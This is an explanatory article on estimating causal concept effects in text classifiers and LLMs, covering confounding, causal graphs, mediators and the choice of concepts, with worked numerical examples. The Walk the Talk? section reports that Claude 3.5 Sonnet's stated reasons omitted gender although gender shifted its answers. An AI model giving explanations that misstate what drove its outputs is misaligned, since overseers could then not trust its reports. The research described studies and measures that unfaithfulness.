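# Choosing treated and control concepts for causal explanations of NLP models: causal graphs and hidden confounders

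## Why can correlated concepts mislead an explanation of a text model?

A causal explanation of a text model is an estimate of how much a property of a text changes the model's output. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, produce these explanations with tools from causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to distinguish causes from associations. A simple example of a text model is a sentiment classifier, a program that takes a news article and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that its tone is positive. Developers build one by fitting millions of parameters to example articles, but a reader cannot tell from these parameters why one article scored 0.8 and another 0.3. In an explanation of those scores, the classifier is called the explained model.

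People seldom explain a text in terms of single words. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) uses concepts, which are higher-level properties such as the topic of a text, its formality, its use of adjectives or the person it discusses. A concept is more than the words that most obviously express it. Feder and colleagues point out that if someone deleted a politician's name from an article, a separate classifier trained to recognise who the article is about would probably still get it right from the remaining text. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for preferring concepts, which is that people communicate in units that mean something to them, whereas a model can process pixels or word fragments equally well.

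Concepts occur together in text, so a concept can correlate with a model's output without causing it. *CausaLM* gives the example of a commentary on CNN's website about a State of the Union address by Donald Trump. It names Trump, Ronald Reagan and Nancy Pelosi, and its adjectives range from "masterful" and "sunny" to "petty" and "vindictive". If a sentiment classifier scores the piece as negative, the cause could be the adjectives, Trump's name, or the topics that come with him. Liberal commentators tend to use harsher adjectives for conservative politicians, and conservative commentators for liberal ones, so across a large collection of articles both the name and the adjectives will correlate with low scores, whichever of them the classifier depends on.

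### Observing a concept and setting it

If we want to measure how the adjectives in an article affect the classifier's score, the adjectives are the treated concept and the score is the outcome. The political figure is then a confounder, which is a common cause of the treated concept and the outcome. The figure an article discusses influences the adjectives its author chooses, and also influences the score in other ways, such as through the name itself. This makes the adjectives and the score correlated even where the adjectives have no effect.

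Causal inference has a notation that distinguishes setting a concept from observing it. The expression do(C = c), due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means giving a concept C the value c from outside. Bjøru and colleagues describe this as assigning the value while breaking the concept's dependence on its own causes. For the news articles, this would mean that an editor puts positive adjectives into every article, whoever it is about. Observing positive adjectives means selecting the articles that already have them, which include a disproportionate number about politicians whom commentators like. If X is a text and f(X) is the explained model's output on it, the mean output over the edited articles is E[f(X) | do(C = 1)], and the mean over the selected articles is E[f(X) | C = 1], where C = 1 means that the concept is present. According to Feder and colleagues, the two means are equal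 when nothing confounds the concept, and rarely otherwise.

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average change in the output when someone sets a concept to one value instead of another:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the mean score if every text had the concept minus the mean score if none did, with everything the concept does not influence left unchanged. A positive CaCE means that the concept raises the score. The definition in *CausaLM* adds up the absolute changes in the probability of each label, so it gives the size of the shift but not its direction. For example, if the probabilities of three labels go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

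An average can hide a good deal. A model might add 0.40 for positive adjectives in half of all articles and nothing in the other half; its CaCE would be 0.20, a change that occurs in no article at all. For a single text, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE):

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Here x is the actual text, in which the concept has the value c; c′ is the new value; and U = u is the state of affairs in which the author wrote. In the restaurant reviews that Abraham and colleagues studied, u is one diner's evaluation of one restaurant, and the ICaCE of food quality is how much the model's output would change if the food had been bad and the rest of the visit the same. The definition uses an expectation because an author could word the altered review in more than one way. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon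 and colleagues (2026) use the same two quantities for large language models (LLMs). They hold that a local explanation, which covers one prediction, should estimate the ICaCE, and that a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour over a whole population of texts, should estimate the CaCE.

Neither quantity is there to be read off a collection of articles, because each article exists in one version only. What one can always compute is a plain difference of means, which the literature calls CONEXP, for "conditional expectation":

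CONEXP = E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0]

One way to estimate a concept's effect is to subtract the model's mean output on texts that lack the concept from its mean output on texts that have it. This is the CaCE formula without the do-operators. The method is appealing because it needs no access to the model's internals, no labels for any other concept and no second version of any text.

### How 0.20 becomes 0.35

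Suppose the model being explained starts each article's score at 0, then adds 0.20 if the article has positive adjectives and 0.30 if it names a certain figure. Of 1,000 articles, half have positive adjectives. The figure appears in 80% of the articles with positive adjectives and in 30% of those without.

| Articles | Mean score with positive adjectives | Mean score without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
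| Figure named | 0.50 (400 articles) | 0.30 (150 articles) | 0.20 |
| Figure not named | 0.20 (100 articles) | 0.00 (350 articles) | 0.20 |
| All | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The bottom row is CONEXP, which equals 0.20 + 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.35. This is the effect of the adjectives, plus the effect of the figure multiplied by how much more often the figure appears with positive adjectives. But changing the adjectives in any one of these articles and leaving the figure alone would move the score by exactly 0.20. The remaining 0.15 comes from the figure. More data would not help, because a million articles with the same proportions would also give 0.35.

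The error can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If naming the figure lowered the score by 0.50 instead of raising it by 0.30, the same calculation would give 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and positive adjectives would seem to lower the score slightly.

To correct the estimate, the analyst can compare articles that name the figure separately from those that do not. In both groups, articles with positive adjectives score 0.20 higher than those without. The figure's presence does not vary within each row of the table, so it cannot contribute to the difference. The figure is now a control concept, one that the analyst holds fixed while the treated concept changes.

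This works because the example stipulates that the figure is the only confounder, which the 1,000 articles could not establish. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prove a related general result in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. They require only that an explanation method rank one concept above another exactly when its causal effect is larger. For any method that uses only the observed data, they show that one can slightly modify the process that generates the texts, and choose a model, so that the method ranks two changes incorrectly. The proof adds an unmeasured confounder that leaves the texts looking the same but reverses the order of the true effects. An analyst therefore also needs assumptions about how the texts were generated.

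### From images to text

CaCE comes from computer vision. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical classifier trained to detect bicycles in photographs where cars and bicycles often appear together. Editing out the cars would leave the bicycle score virtually unchanged, so cars have no causal effect on it. Many explanation methods would still identify cars as a reason for the classification.

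They tested this on images they drew themselves. Each image held one bar, horizontal or vertical, coloured red or green. The classifier had to identify the bar's orientation, and colour was the concept. They could recolour any bar without changing anything else and measure the true effect from the change in the classifier's output. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars were red, against 40% of the vertical ones. The true effect of colour was 0.00. CONEXP estimated it at 0.21, and TCAV, an established method based on a concept's direction inside the network, gave 0.76 on its own scale.

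The figure of 0.21 is close to the difference that the correlation alone would produce. With equal numbers of each orientation, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a classifier that gets every orientation right without using colour will still output "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars.

When Goyal and colleagues made the correlation nearly perfect, with 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars red, the true effect rose to 0.58, while CONEXP was 1.00. Colour now predicted the class so well that the classifier partly relied on it. A correlation in the data can therefore distort the explanation, but the model can also learn to use it during training, which makes the effect real. CONEXP was too high in both datasets, but in this one it partly reflected a real effect.

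For photographs, Goyal and colleagues approximated the do-operator with a generative model that produces pairs of images differing in one concept. Feder and Shalit, two of the four authors, then applied the idea to language in *CausaLM* with Oved and Reichart. In 2021 they judged it very hard to generate the same article about a different politician with its other concepts intact, so they altered the model's internal encoding of the text instead. That difficulty has passed, but the definitions are still used. Toker and colleagues apply them to LLMs that screen CVs, among other tasks, and report that some of these models, including GPT-4o, respond very little when a candidate's demographic attributes change. They suspect that the developers trained the models to be less sensitive to these attributes.

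### Suspicions of political bias

In Feder and colleagues' example, an analyst who notices that a classifier's scores correlate with the politician named may conclude that the classifier is politically biased. If the scores depend only on the adjectives, that conclusion is wrong, and the classifier works as its developers intended.

In the constructed example of 1,000 articles, suppose now that positive adjectives add 0.20 to the model's score and naming the figure adds nothing. Positive adjectives appear in 400 of the 550 articles that name the figure, but in only 100 of the other 450. CONEXP for the figure is then 0.20 × (0.73 − 0.22), or about 0.10, which is a false alarm because the name has no effect on the score. The opposite mistake, missing a real effect, seems to me more worrying for anyone auditing a model.

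Suppose the model did take 0.10 off the score of every article that names the figure. The more flattering adjectives used to describe the figure would cancel the penalty almost exactly, so CONEXP would be close to zero and would not reveal the bias.

When the concept is a name, researchers can often set it directly. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had four LLMs label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The models labeled each statement once without a party name and once with each of four parties named as the speaker. The Greens and the Freedom Party write different things about immigration, so comparing their own statements would have mixed the effect of the name with the effect of the content. With the wording fixed, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely,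 and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, did the same with people on a much larger scale. They put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from news reports and asked seven LLMs, in six languages, for the sentiment towards the person named. The predictions varied with the name in all 42 combinations of model and language, and on average they were more favourable to left and centrist politicians than to those on the right and far right. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, use the term entity bias for such differences, which come from the name and not the surrounding content. They report a negative bias towards right-conservative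 parties in tests based on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions.

These experiments rule out the adjectives as the explanation. But they measure the effect of a name in sentences that could be about almost anyone, because Elbouanani and colleagues kept only sentences in which swapping the name produced nothing false or ungrammatical. The political figure in the CNN commentary is a broader concept that comes with its own topics and associated people.

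It also matters which variable the researcher has set. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) audited a Polish sentiment model from their own laboratory by feeding it the names of 24 politicians, alone and inside fixed sentences. The bare names scored between 42.3 and 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and party and gender together accounted for about two thirds of the variance. After they removed the training texts that mentioned these politicians and retrained the model, the share fell to 42%. The name certainly affects the score, because nothing else in the input changed. The claim that party is the reason is weaker, since nobody assigned the politicians to their parties, and members of one party may have other things in common. Plisiecki and colleagues checked gender, public trust and the tone of the training texts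 that mentioned each politician, and party accounted for more of the variance than any of these alone. But their regressions had 22 observations, and only two of the politicians were women.

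## What does a causal graph of a text say?

A causal graph is a diagram of the modeller's assumptions about how a text came about, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes. For a news article, the variables are the concepts, such as the political figure it covers, along with the text and the explained model's output. An arrow from the political figure to the text means that writing about someone else could change the text. A missing arrow is usually a stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct effect. Gat and colleagues treat such a graph as the first requirement of any method for estimating causal effects. They do not require a full description of how the texts arise, so a graph can show that the figure influences the adjectives without showing by how much.

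### From concepts to text to score

Feder and colleagues draw three graphs of the running example. The top one describes how the articles came about. The adjectives and the political figure each have an arrow to the text, the text has an arrow to its encoding, and the encoding has an arrow to the score. The encoding, φ(X), is the list of numbers into which a language model (BERT, in their experiments) converts the text X before the classifier scores it. As equations, the part of the graph that produces the text is:

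(C0, …, Ck) = h(εC)

X = g(C0, …, Ck, εX)

Each C is a concept with the value 1 or 0, so C0 could stand for positive adjectives and C1 for a particular figure. The term εC stands for everything that led the author to these concepts, and the function h turns it into a value for each concept. The function g turns the concepts into words, and it also depends on εX, which covers everything else that shapes the wording, such as style and length. Nobody knows h or g for real news articles, but the definitions of causal effects do not require knowing them.

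Feder and colleagues assume that the two noise terms, εC and εX, are independent, so whatever leads an author to a concept influences the wording only through the concepts on the list. Suppose a newspaper often covers one politician and also favours short, sarcastic sentences. The newspaper then influences both noise terms, and the assumption fails unless the modeller adds sarcasm to the list. Independence is a strong assumption when the list has only two concepts. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that many more concepts could generate a text, including its topics and the sentiment the author wants to convey.

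In the middle graph, a different process writes the text without the treated concept:

X′ = g′(C1, …, Ck, ε′X)

C0 is missing from the right-hand side, so the adjectives no longer have an arrow to the text. g′ generates the text as if the concept had never existed. The do-operator is slightly different because it gives the concept a value and keeps the arrows that lead out of it. Feder and colleagues also require g′ to use the remaining concepts as g does. Without this condition, a process that always produced an empty text would qualify, since adjectives would have no influence on its output.

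The bottom graph represents a change to the encoding instead of the text. Feder and colleagues treat the concepts as if they generated the encoding directly, which they describe as an approximation. They want an encoder that gives the same result for any two texts that differ only in the treated concept. The CNN commentary would still contain "masterful" and "petty", but the classifier would receive the same numbers as if those words were absent. The modeller doesn't have to write a new article, but has to trust that the new encoder has dropped only the adjectives.

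### The dashed edge

A dashed edge joins the adjectives and the political figure. In the caption, Feder and colleagues describe this edge as a possible hidden confounder of the two concepts, but in the text they say that one concept may affect the other or both may have a common cause. The equations don't settle which, because h produces all the concept values at once, with no separate equation for each.

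All three possibilities are easy to imagine in a newsroom. A commentator who dislikes a politician may describe her harshly, in which case the politician influences the adjectives. An editor who wants a flattering profile may pick a politician who suits it, in which case the planned adjectives influence the choice of politician. Or the newspaper's political line may determine both whom it covers and how it describes them.

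In the example of 1,000 articles, the model adds 0.20 for positive adjectives and 0.30 for naming the figure. CONEXP, the plain difference of means, was 0.35. How much of this difference is an effect of the adjectives depends on the dashed edge.

| Assumed relation | Mean score if every article had positive adjectives | Mean score if none did | Effect of the adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure influences the adjectives | 0.365 | 0.165 | 0.20 |
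| A common cause influences both | 0.365 | 0.165 | 0.20 |
| The adjectives influence the figure | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

If the figure influences the adjectives, rewriting the adjectives in every article does not change whom the articles are about. The figure still appears in 55% of them and contributes 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 to the mean in both columns. The effect of the adjectives is therefore 0.20, and the other 0.15 of CONEXP is confounding. The same is true if a common cause influences both the figure and the adjectives. But if the adjectives influence the figure, putting positive adjectives into every article would raise the figure's share to 80%, as in the articles that already have them, and removing them would lower it to 30%, as in the rest. All of the 0.35 is then an effect of the adjectives, and CONEXP is correct.

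An analyst who holds the figure fixed gets 0.20 in all three cases. When the adjectives cause the figure, holding it fixed discards part of the effect.

### Direct and total effects

The 0.35 in the last row is a total effect, which is the change in the output when someone sets a concept and everything it influences responds. The 0.20 is the direct effect, which is the change when the other concepts stay as they are. The remaining 0.15 is the indirect effect through the figure, which is a mediator, a concept through which the adjectives have part of their effect. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total because the model adds the contributions of the adjectives and the figure. If it gave positive adjectives more weight in articles that name the figure, the direct effect would be different in those articles than in the others.

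Gat and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a patient who tells a doctor online that she has a severe cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste. A classifier estimates which diseases she may have. In their graph, a severe cough can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. To estimate the direct effect of the cough, they ask GPT-4 to rewrite the message with a milder cough and leave the other two symptoms unchanged. To estimate the total effect, they fix only the sense of taste and tell GPT-4 that the cough could affect the throat. In one of the two resulting messages, the sore throat became milder too.

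The indirect effect in the news example is 0.30 × 0.50. The 0.30 is a property of the model, but the 0.50 depends on the people who write the articles, because it measures how much more often they include the figure when the adjectives are positive. If they changed their habits, the total effect could fall from 0.35 to 0.20 without any change to the model. The direct effect is therefore usually the better measure of what the model responds to, but a newspaper that wanted to know how a kinder tone would change its scores would need the total effect.

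The distinction also matters in an audit for political bias. In the earlier false alarm, naming the figure added nothing to the score, but CONEXP for the figure was still about 0.10. If the figure influences the adjectives, they are a mediator when the figure is the treated concept. The 0.10 is then also the figure's total effect, because writing about someone else would change the adjectives and so lower the average score. Two auditors could correctly report different results for the same model, one a direct effect of zero and the other a total effect of 0.10, if they stated which effect they meant.

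Feder and colleagues assume that one can change the treated concept without changing any of the others. Under this assumption, their equations define a direct effect, which is 0.20 in the example whichever way the dashed edge points. In an appendix, they accept that the assumption can fail. When the treated concept causes another one, their estimate includes both the direct and the indirect effect, because no encoding can drop all information about a cause and keep all information about its consequence. Toker and colleagues instead pass a change in one concept on to every concept it influences before an LLM writes the new text.

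Some concepts cannot be changed one at a time. In one set of experiments, Feder and colleagues used topics from a statistical model that treats each review as a mixture, for example 30% about films and 70% about other things. The shares must add up to 100%, so a review that is less about films has to be more about something else. They recorded only whether each topic's share was above or below the median, which loosens the constraint but does not remove it.

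### Only the text reaches the model

Most causal graphs describe the world, where an outcome can have unrecorded causes. A patient's age, for example, may influence which drug a doctor prescribes and, separately, how quickly the patient recovers. In a graph for explaining a text model, the outcome is the model's output, and the model's only input is the text, so every path from a concept to the output passes through the text. The newspaper that published an article can affect the article's score only by affecting its words, so two articles with the same words get the same score regardless of who wrote them.

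In Gat and colleagues' graph of restaurant reviews, food, service, ambiance and noise each have an arrow to the review and another to the star rating. A diner can take off a star because of the noise without mentioning it, so noise can influence the diner's rating directly, but it can influence the model's prediction only through the review.

This makes explaining a model easier in one respect than estimating the effect of a drug. Nobody can observe how a treated patient would have recovered without treatment, but an analyst who had the article as it would have been with different adjectives could run the model on it to get the missing score. The only difficulty is obtaining that text, or an encoding that can stand in for it.

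Any confounder has to leave some trace in the words, but the analyst may have no label for that trace, so an unmeasured concept can still bias an explanation. Holding the whole text fixed would not solve the problem, because the output would then never change and every concept would have an effect of zero. The analyst has to hold particular concepts fixed instead, and can choose suitable ones from the graph using a rule called the backdoor criterion.

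### Training texts and explanation texts

Concepts can be correlated in the texts that developers train a model on and in the texts, sometimes the same ones, that an analyst later uses to explain it. Correlations in the training texts shape what the model learns, while those in the explanation texts can bias the analyst's estimate of what it has learned.

In the example of 1,000 articles, the 0.20 and 0.30 come from training, while the 80% and 30% describe the articles the analyst happens to have. Suppose the analyst draws 100 articles from each of the four groups, with or without positive adjectives and with or without the figure's name. The figure is now named equally often in articles with and without positive adjectives, and the explanation changes to a difference of means of 0.20, although the model is the same.

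Feder and colleagues studied the effect of training correlations by deleting sentences from a collection of reviews. To create a moderate correlation between adjectives and sentiment, they ranked the sentences by their proportion of adjectives and deleted the top half of those from negative reviews. For a strong correlation, they also deleted the bottom half of those from positive reviews. To measure the true effect of adjectives, they compared the classifier's output on each text before and after removing all the adjectives.

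| Version of the reviews | Correlation between adjectives and positive label | True effect of adjectives | CONEXP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 0.397 | 0.010 |
| Moderate correlation | 0.40 | 0.376 | 0.094 |
| Strong correlation | 0.76 | 0.634 | 0.126 |

The moderate correlation made no clear difference to the true effect, but the strong one raised it by 60%. As with Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars, this increase is not an error in the explanation. CONEXP was too high in the constructed example, but here it was far too low in every version, probably in part because adjectives can praise or condemn, so their effects cancel out in a difference of means.

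Feder and colleagues changed the test texts in the same way as the training texts, so the figure of 0.634 comes from a different mix of sentences, which may account for some of the increase. Another of their results suggests that training did matter. The classifier trained on the strongly correlated reviews was right 75.0% of the time on the original mix. A classifier trained on the same reviews, but with information about adjectives removed from its encoding, was right 79.3% of the time. The ordinary classifier had apparently learned to depend on adjectives in a way that stopped working once the correlation was gone.

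The change is even larger in their experiment with names. They generated sentences about people's moods from templates and trained a classifier to recognise the mood. When the person's race was almost uncorrelated with the mood, replacing a name common among European Americans with one common among African Americans, or the reverse, shifted the output by 0.014. When they made race and mood correlate in the data, the same replacement shifted it by 0.345. A causal explanation should not correct for this correlation, because it is the source of the racial bias that an auditor would look for.

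Toker and colleagues keep the two collections separate in their benchmark, with 1,500 texts for the explained model and 500 for the explanation methods. They judge an explanation by what the model does, even if the model has learned a spurious correlation.

### Where the graph comes from

Sometimes the modeller knows part of the graph from how the data were made. Feder and colleagues wrote the templates for the mood sentences and filled in the names themselves, so they could ensure that gender and race did not influence each other. Otherwise the graph must come from people who know the subject. Feder and colleagues suggest that in medicine, a doctor who knows the likely confounders can help draw it, but that this is harder for text in general. Toker and colleagues adapted one of their graphs from a study of violence against nurses in Minnesota and based two others on patterns in real-world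 statistics.

Annotators can also help by labelling the value of each concept in each text, although these labels don't give the arrows between concepts. For example, the people who labelled the restaurant reviews recorded whether each one was positive, negative or neutral about the food, service, ambiance and noise.

One cannot infer the arrows from the texts either. Of the 1,000 articles, 400 have positive adjectives and name the figure. One can calculate this share from the 50% of articles that have positive adjectives, 80% of which name the figure, or from the 55% that name the figure, about 73% of which have positive adjectives. Both calculations give 40%, and both methods also give the correct shares for the other three groups. With three or more concepts, certain patterns of independence can rule out some graphs, but several usually remain.

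Evidence about the causal direction has to come from outside the collection of texts. The modeller could ask editors how they commission articles, or assign politicians to writers at random and see whether the adjectives change. Gat and colleagues expect that finding concepts and drawing graphs will gradually become more automatic and depend less on human experts.

An analyst who doesn't draw a causal graph still makes causal assumptions. Feder and colleagues point out that explanation methods without a graph face the same correlated variables. An analyst who reports 0.35 as the effect of the adjectives has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the adjectives influence the figure and that nothing influences both the adjectives and the figure. If the analyst draws the assumption as an arrow, an editor who knows that the paper chooses its subjects first can object to it.

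## How does a modeller choose the treated concept?

A causal graph may contain many concepts, and the modeller has to decide which one to change. Four requirements help to narrow the choice:

- The concept expresses a hypothesis about the explained model that could turn out to be false.
- Someone can label it, which means stating its value for every text.
- It can vary while the other concepts stay fixed.
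- Changing it has one clear meaning, so two people asked to make the change would do roughly the same thing.

Few concepts meet all four.

| Concept | Hypothesis about the classifier | How to label it | Can it change alone? | What changing it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Its scores depend on descriptive words | Automatic tagger | Usually | Deleting them, or making them kinder or harsher |
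| Political figure | It is politically biased | Easy for the name, harder for everything else about the person | Rarely | Swapping the name, or writing about someone else |
| Topic | It scores some subjects lower | Topic model | No | Replacing it with any of several other topics |
| Gender | It treats men and women differently | Names and pronouns | Usually, in short sentences | Switching female to male, or hiding the gender |
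| Writing style | It depends on how an author writes | Proxies such as word length | Rarely | Many different rewrites |

Feder and colleagues chose adjectives partly because earlier research had found them important in sentiment classification. Adjectives are also convenient because a program can tag them accurately and deleting one usually leaves a grammatical sentence. For example, "It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table". Deletion doesn't work for some sentences, such as "The service was terrible", which would become "The service was".

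Writing style can matter far more, but it is much harder to treat. Feder and colleagues imagine a doctor who writes long-winded notes and sees unusually many patients with severe depression. A model trained on these notes could learn to use the style to predict depression, and then fail on the notes of a doctor who writes briefly. To test for this, an analyst might replace long words with short synonyms, but that could also alter the medical content. Word length also varies within a note, because the vital signs section uses short words whoever writes it. According to Feder and colleagues, no test can show in advance whether such a rewrite would change other concepts.

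### Three treatments called "adjectives"

Deleting a politician's name from an article may leave the score unchanged even if the political figure has an effect, because the rest of the article can still reveal who it is about. Feder and colleagues similarly distinguish adjectives from the more abstract notion that interests the analyst, which adjectives only partly express. Deleting the adjectives measures the literal impact of those words.

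Their experiments on reviews don't quite reach that notion, because both the deletions and the altered encoder treat adjectives as a part of speech.

An analyst could mean at least three different things by the effect of adjectives. Of seven adjectives in the CNN commentary, three are favourable ("iconic", "masterful" and "sunny") and four are unfavourable ("petty", "angry", "vindictive" and "deceptive"). The commentary also expresses disapproval through words that are not adjectives, such as "snub" and "ostentatiously". Suppose a classifier adds 0.05 to the score for each favourable word and subtracts 0.05 for each unfavourable one.

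| Treated concept | Change to the text | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives as a part of speech | Delete all seven | −0.15 + 0.20 = +0.05 |
| Positive adjectives | Delete the three favourable ones | −0.15 |
| Evaluative tone | Replace all six unfavourable words with favourable ones | 6 × 0.10 = +0.60 |

All three numbers are correct for the same article and classifier, so if an analyst reports only "the effect of adjectives", the reader can't tell which one they mean.

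### Removing a concept and switching its value

An analyst can remove a concept from a text or switch it to another value. Removing gender means the text no longer indicates whether a person is male or female, while switching it turns "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" into "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". Removing gender is awkward in English because pronouns such as "he" and "she" reveal it.

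The altered encoding in *CausaLM* can only remove a concept, but for gender and race, Feder and colleagues compared its estimates with the effect of switching the concept's value. They found the two were close, though they still describe the mismatch between removing and switching as a limitation of their method.

Switching a concept and removing it can have quite different effects. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a score of 0.60 if it is about a woman and 0.40 if it is about a man. Switching from female to male lowers the score by 0.20. If the classifier gives 0.50 when the gender is unknown, removing gender lowers the woman's score by only 0.10. If it instead gives 0.40, the same as for a man, removal lowers the woman's score by 0.20 and leaves the man's unchanged.

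Removal and switching can even have effects in opposite directions. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) examined whether the reasons LLMs give for their answers match the concepts that influence those answers. In one question, a man and a woman have stayed behind after a party. He is talking softly and she is walking around the room. The model must say who was acting calmly and reasonably, or that there is not enough information.

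| Version of the question | How often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the person talking softly |
|---|---|
| Original, with a man talking softly | 26% |
| Genders switched | 5% |
| Genders removed | 84% |

Switching the genders lowered the share by 21 percentage points, which Matton and colleagues interpret as social bias. Removing the genders raised the share by 58 points. When the genders were present, the model mostly declined to choose, probably because its developers had trained it to be cautious about questions that could invite stereotypes. Its explanations never mentioned gender as a reason.

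An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats men and women differently should switch the gender rather than remove it. Removing it tests whether having gender information affects how the model behaves.

Switching a concept's value also requires a sensible alternative. For questions from medical licensing exams, Matton and colleagues only removed concepts, because they could not easily judge what a small change in a clinical value would mean. Their example is changing a patient's ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, from 30 to 35.

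### Topics cannot change alone

Feder and colleagues call adjectives a local concept because individual words or short phrases express them. A topic is a global concept because it is spread over the whole text. This distinction is separate from the one between local and global explanations. The political figure is in between, because the name is local but the subjects and people mentioned with it are not.

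An analyst can change a local concept by finding and editing the words that express it. This doesn't work for a topic, because removing the word "film" from a film review doesn't change what the review is about. Feder and colleagues could not produce counterfactual reviews for topics without completely rewriting the reviews, so they had no true effect to check their estimates against.

A more basic difficulty is that a text's topic shares, θ₁, θ₂, …, θₜ, must sum to 1, so if the first falls by δ, the others rise by δ in total. Suppose that the classifier's score is w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₜθₜ, where each w is the weight of a topic, and that topic j receives a fraction aⱼ of the freed share. The score then changes by:

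−δ × (w₁ − (a₂w₂ + … + aₜwₜ))

The effect of removing the treated topic depends on the weights of the topics that replace it. For example, a review might be 30% about films, 50% about books and 20% about kitchen appliances, with topic weights of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1 respectively. If books replace the whole film share, the score doesn't change. If kitchen appliances replace it, the score falls by 0.15. If both replace it in proportion to their existing shares, the score falls by about 0.04.

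More data would not determine which of these is the effect of the film topic, so the modeller has to specify what replaces that topic as part of the treatment, for instance by asking what happens when a review discusses books instead of films.

### Finding candidates

The simplest way to find a candidate concept is to start with someone's suspicion about the model. A doctor might suspect that a diagnostic model depends on who wrote the notes, and an auditor might suspect political bias. A part-of-speech tagger can supply more candidates with little effort, but only from its existing categories.

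Topic models can suggest concepts without any labels. Feder and colleagues fitted a model with 50 topics to 10,000 reviews, divided equally among books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films. For each of these domains, they chose as the treated topic the one with the largest value of:

average share in the domain − average share in all other domains

For films, for example, they chose a topic that makes up about 28% of the average film review and 6% of the average non-film review, a difference of 22 percentage points. They then excluded the chosen topic and applied the same rule again to find a control topic.

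This rule finds topics that distinguish one domain from another, but those topics can include more than subject matter. The top ten words of the topic chosen for books include "boring", "slow" and "good", and those of the film topic include "bad". If such a topic had a large effect on a sentiment classifier, the opinions in it could be the cause.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) instead search for candidate concepts among features of an LLM's internal activity, then select the relevant ones by hand.

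An LLM can also list the concepts in a text directly. Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt with three worked examples for each dataset and asked it to list the distinct concepts in each question. GPT-4o also assigned each concept to a category, identified its current value and suggested plausible alternatives. It listed 134 concepts for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, or four to five per question, and 314 for 30 medical questions, or about ten per question.

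The 40 categories that GPT-4o produced for the social-bias questions were too narrow to be useful, so Matton and colleagues merged them into three: identity, behaviour and context. They needed broader categories because their statistical model assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, and estimating that size requires several concepts in each category.

They checked the lists by hand for 30 questions, a random half of those in each dataset. Every concept on these lists referred to something in the question. In four of the questions, however, two or three concepts were entangled, so changing one necessarily changed another.

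### When the list is incomplete or its items overlap

Matton and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4o had left out any concepts. They argue, reasonably, that a question has no single correct set of concepts, but this means their check could not detect a missing one. If a concept is not on the list, nobody changes it or measures its effect, so the results could omit the concept that influences the model most.

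Omitting a concept from the list doesn't necessarily distort the effects of the others. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to keep the rest of each question the same, so if it succeeds, unlisted concepts stay fixed too. When an analyst compares different texts instead, an unlisted concept can vary along with the treated one and distort its effect.

Overlapping concepts can make an important piece of information seem irrelevant. One medical question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She is anorexic, calls herself fat and refuses hospital meals, and GPT-4o listed these as three separate concepts. All three LLMs that Matton and colleagues tested cited the eating disorder in every explanation, yet removing it from the question hardly changed their answers. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer it from her behaviour.

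A simple formula shows how this happens. Let A be 1 if the text states the diagnosis and B be 1 if it describes the behaviour, and suppose that either one is enough for the model:

f = 0.30 × max(A, B)

Removing A or B alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 0.30. An analyst who changes one concept at a time would conclude that the eating disorder does not affect the model's output.

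This also affects how to read the main results of *Walk the Talk?*. Matton and colleagues score an LLM by the correlation between how much each concept influences its answers and how often its explanations mention that concept. The scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 on the social-bias questions, but only from 0.30 to 0.50 on the medical ones. Some of this gap may arise because the medical concept lists are longer and contain more concepts that a model can infer from one another.

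Entangled concepts can cause the opposite error. In another medical question, the patient's symptoms were also the reason for the visit, and GPT-4o listed the two as separate concepts. Removing either one removed the same information, so the estimate for each would include the full effect, and adding the estimates would count it twice.

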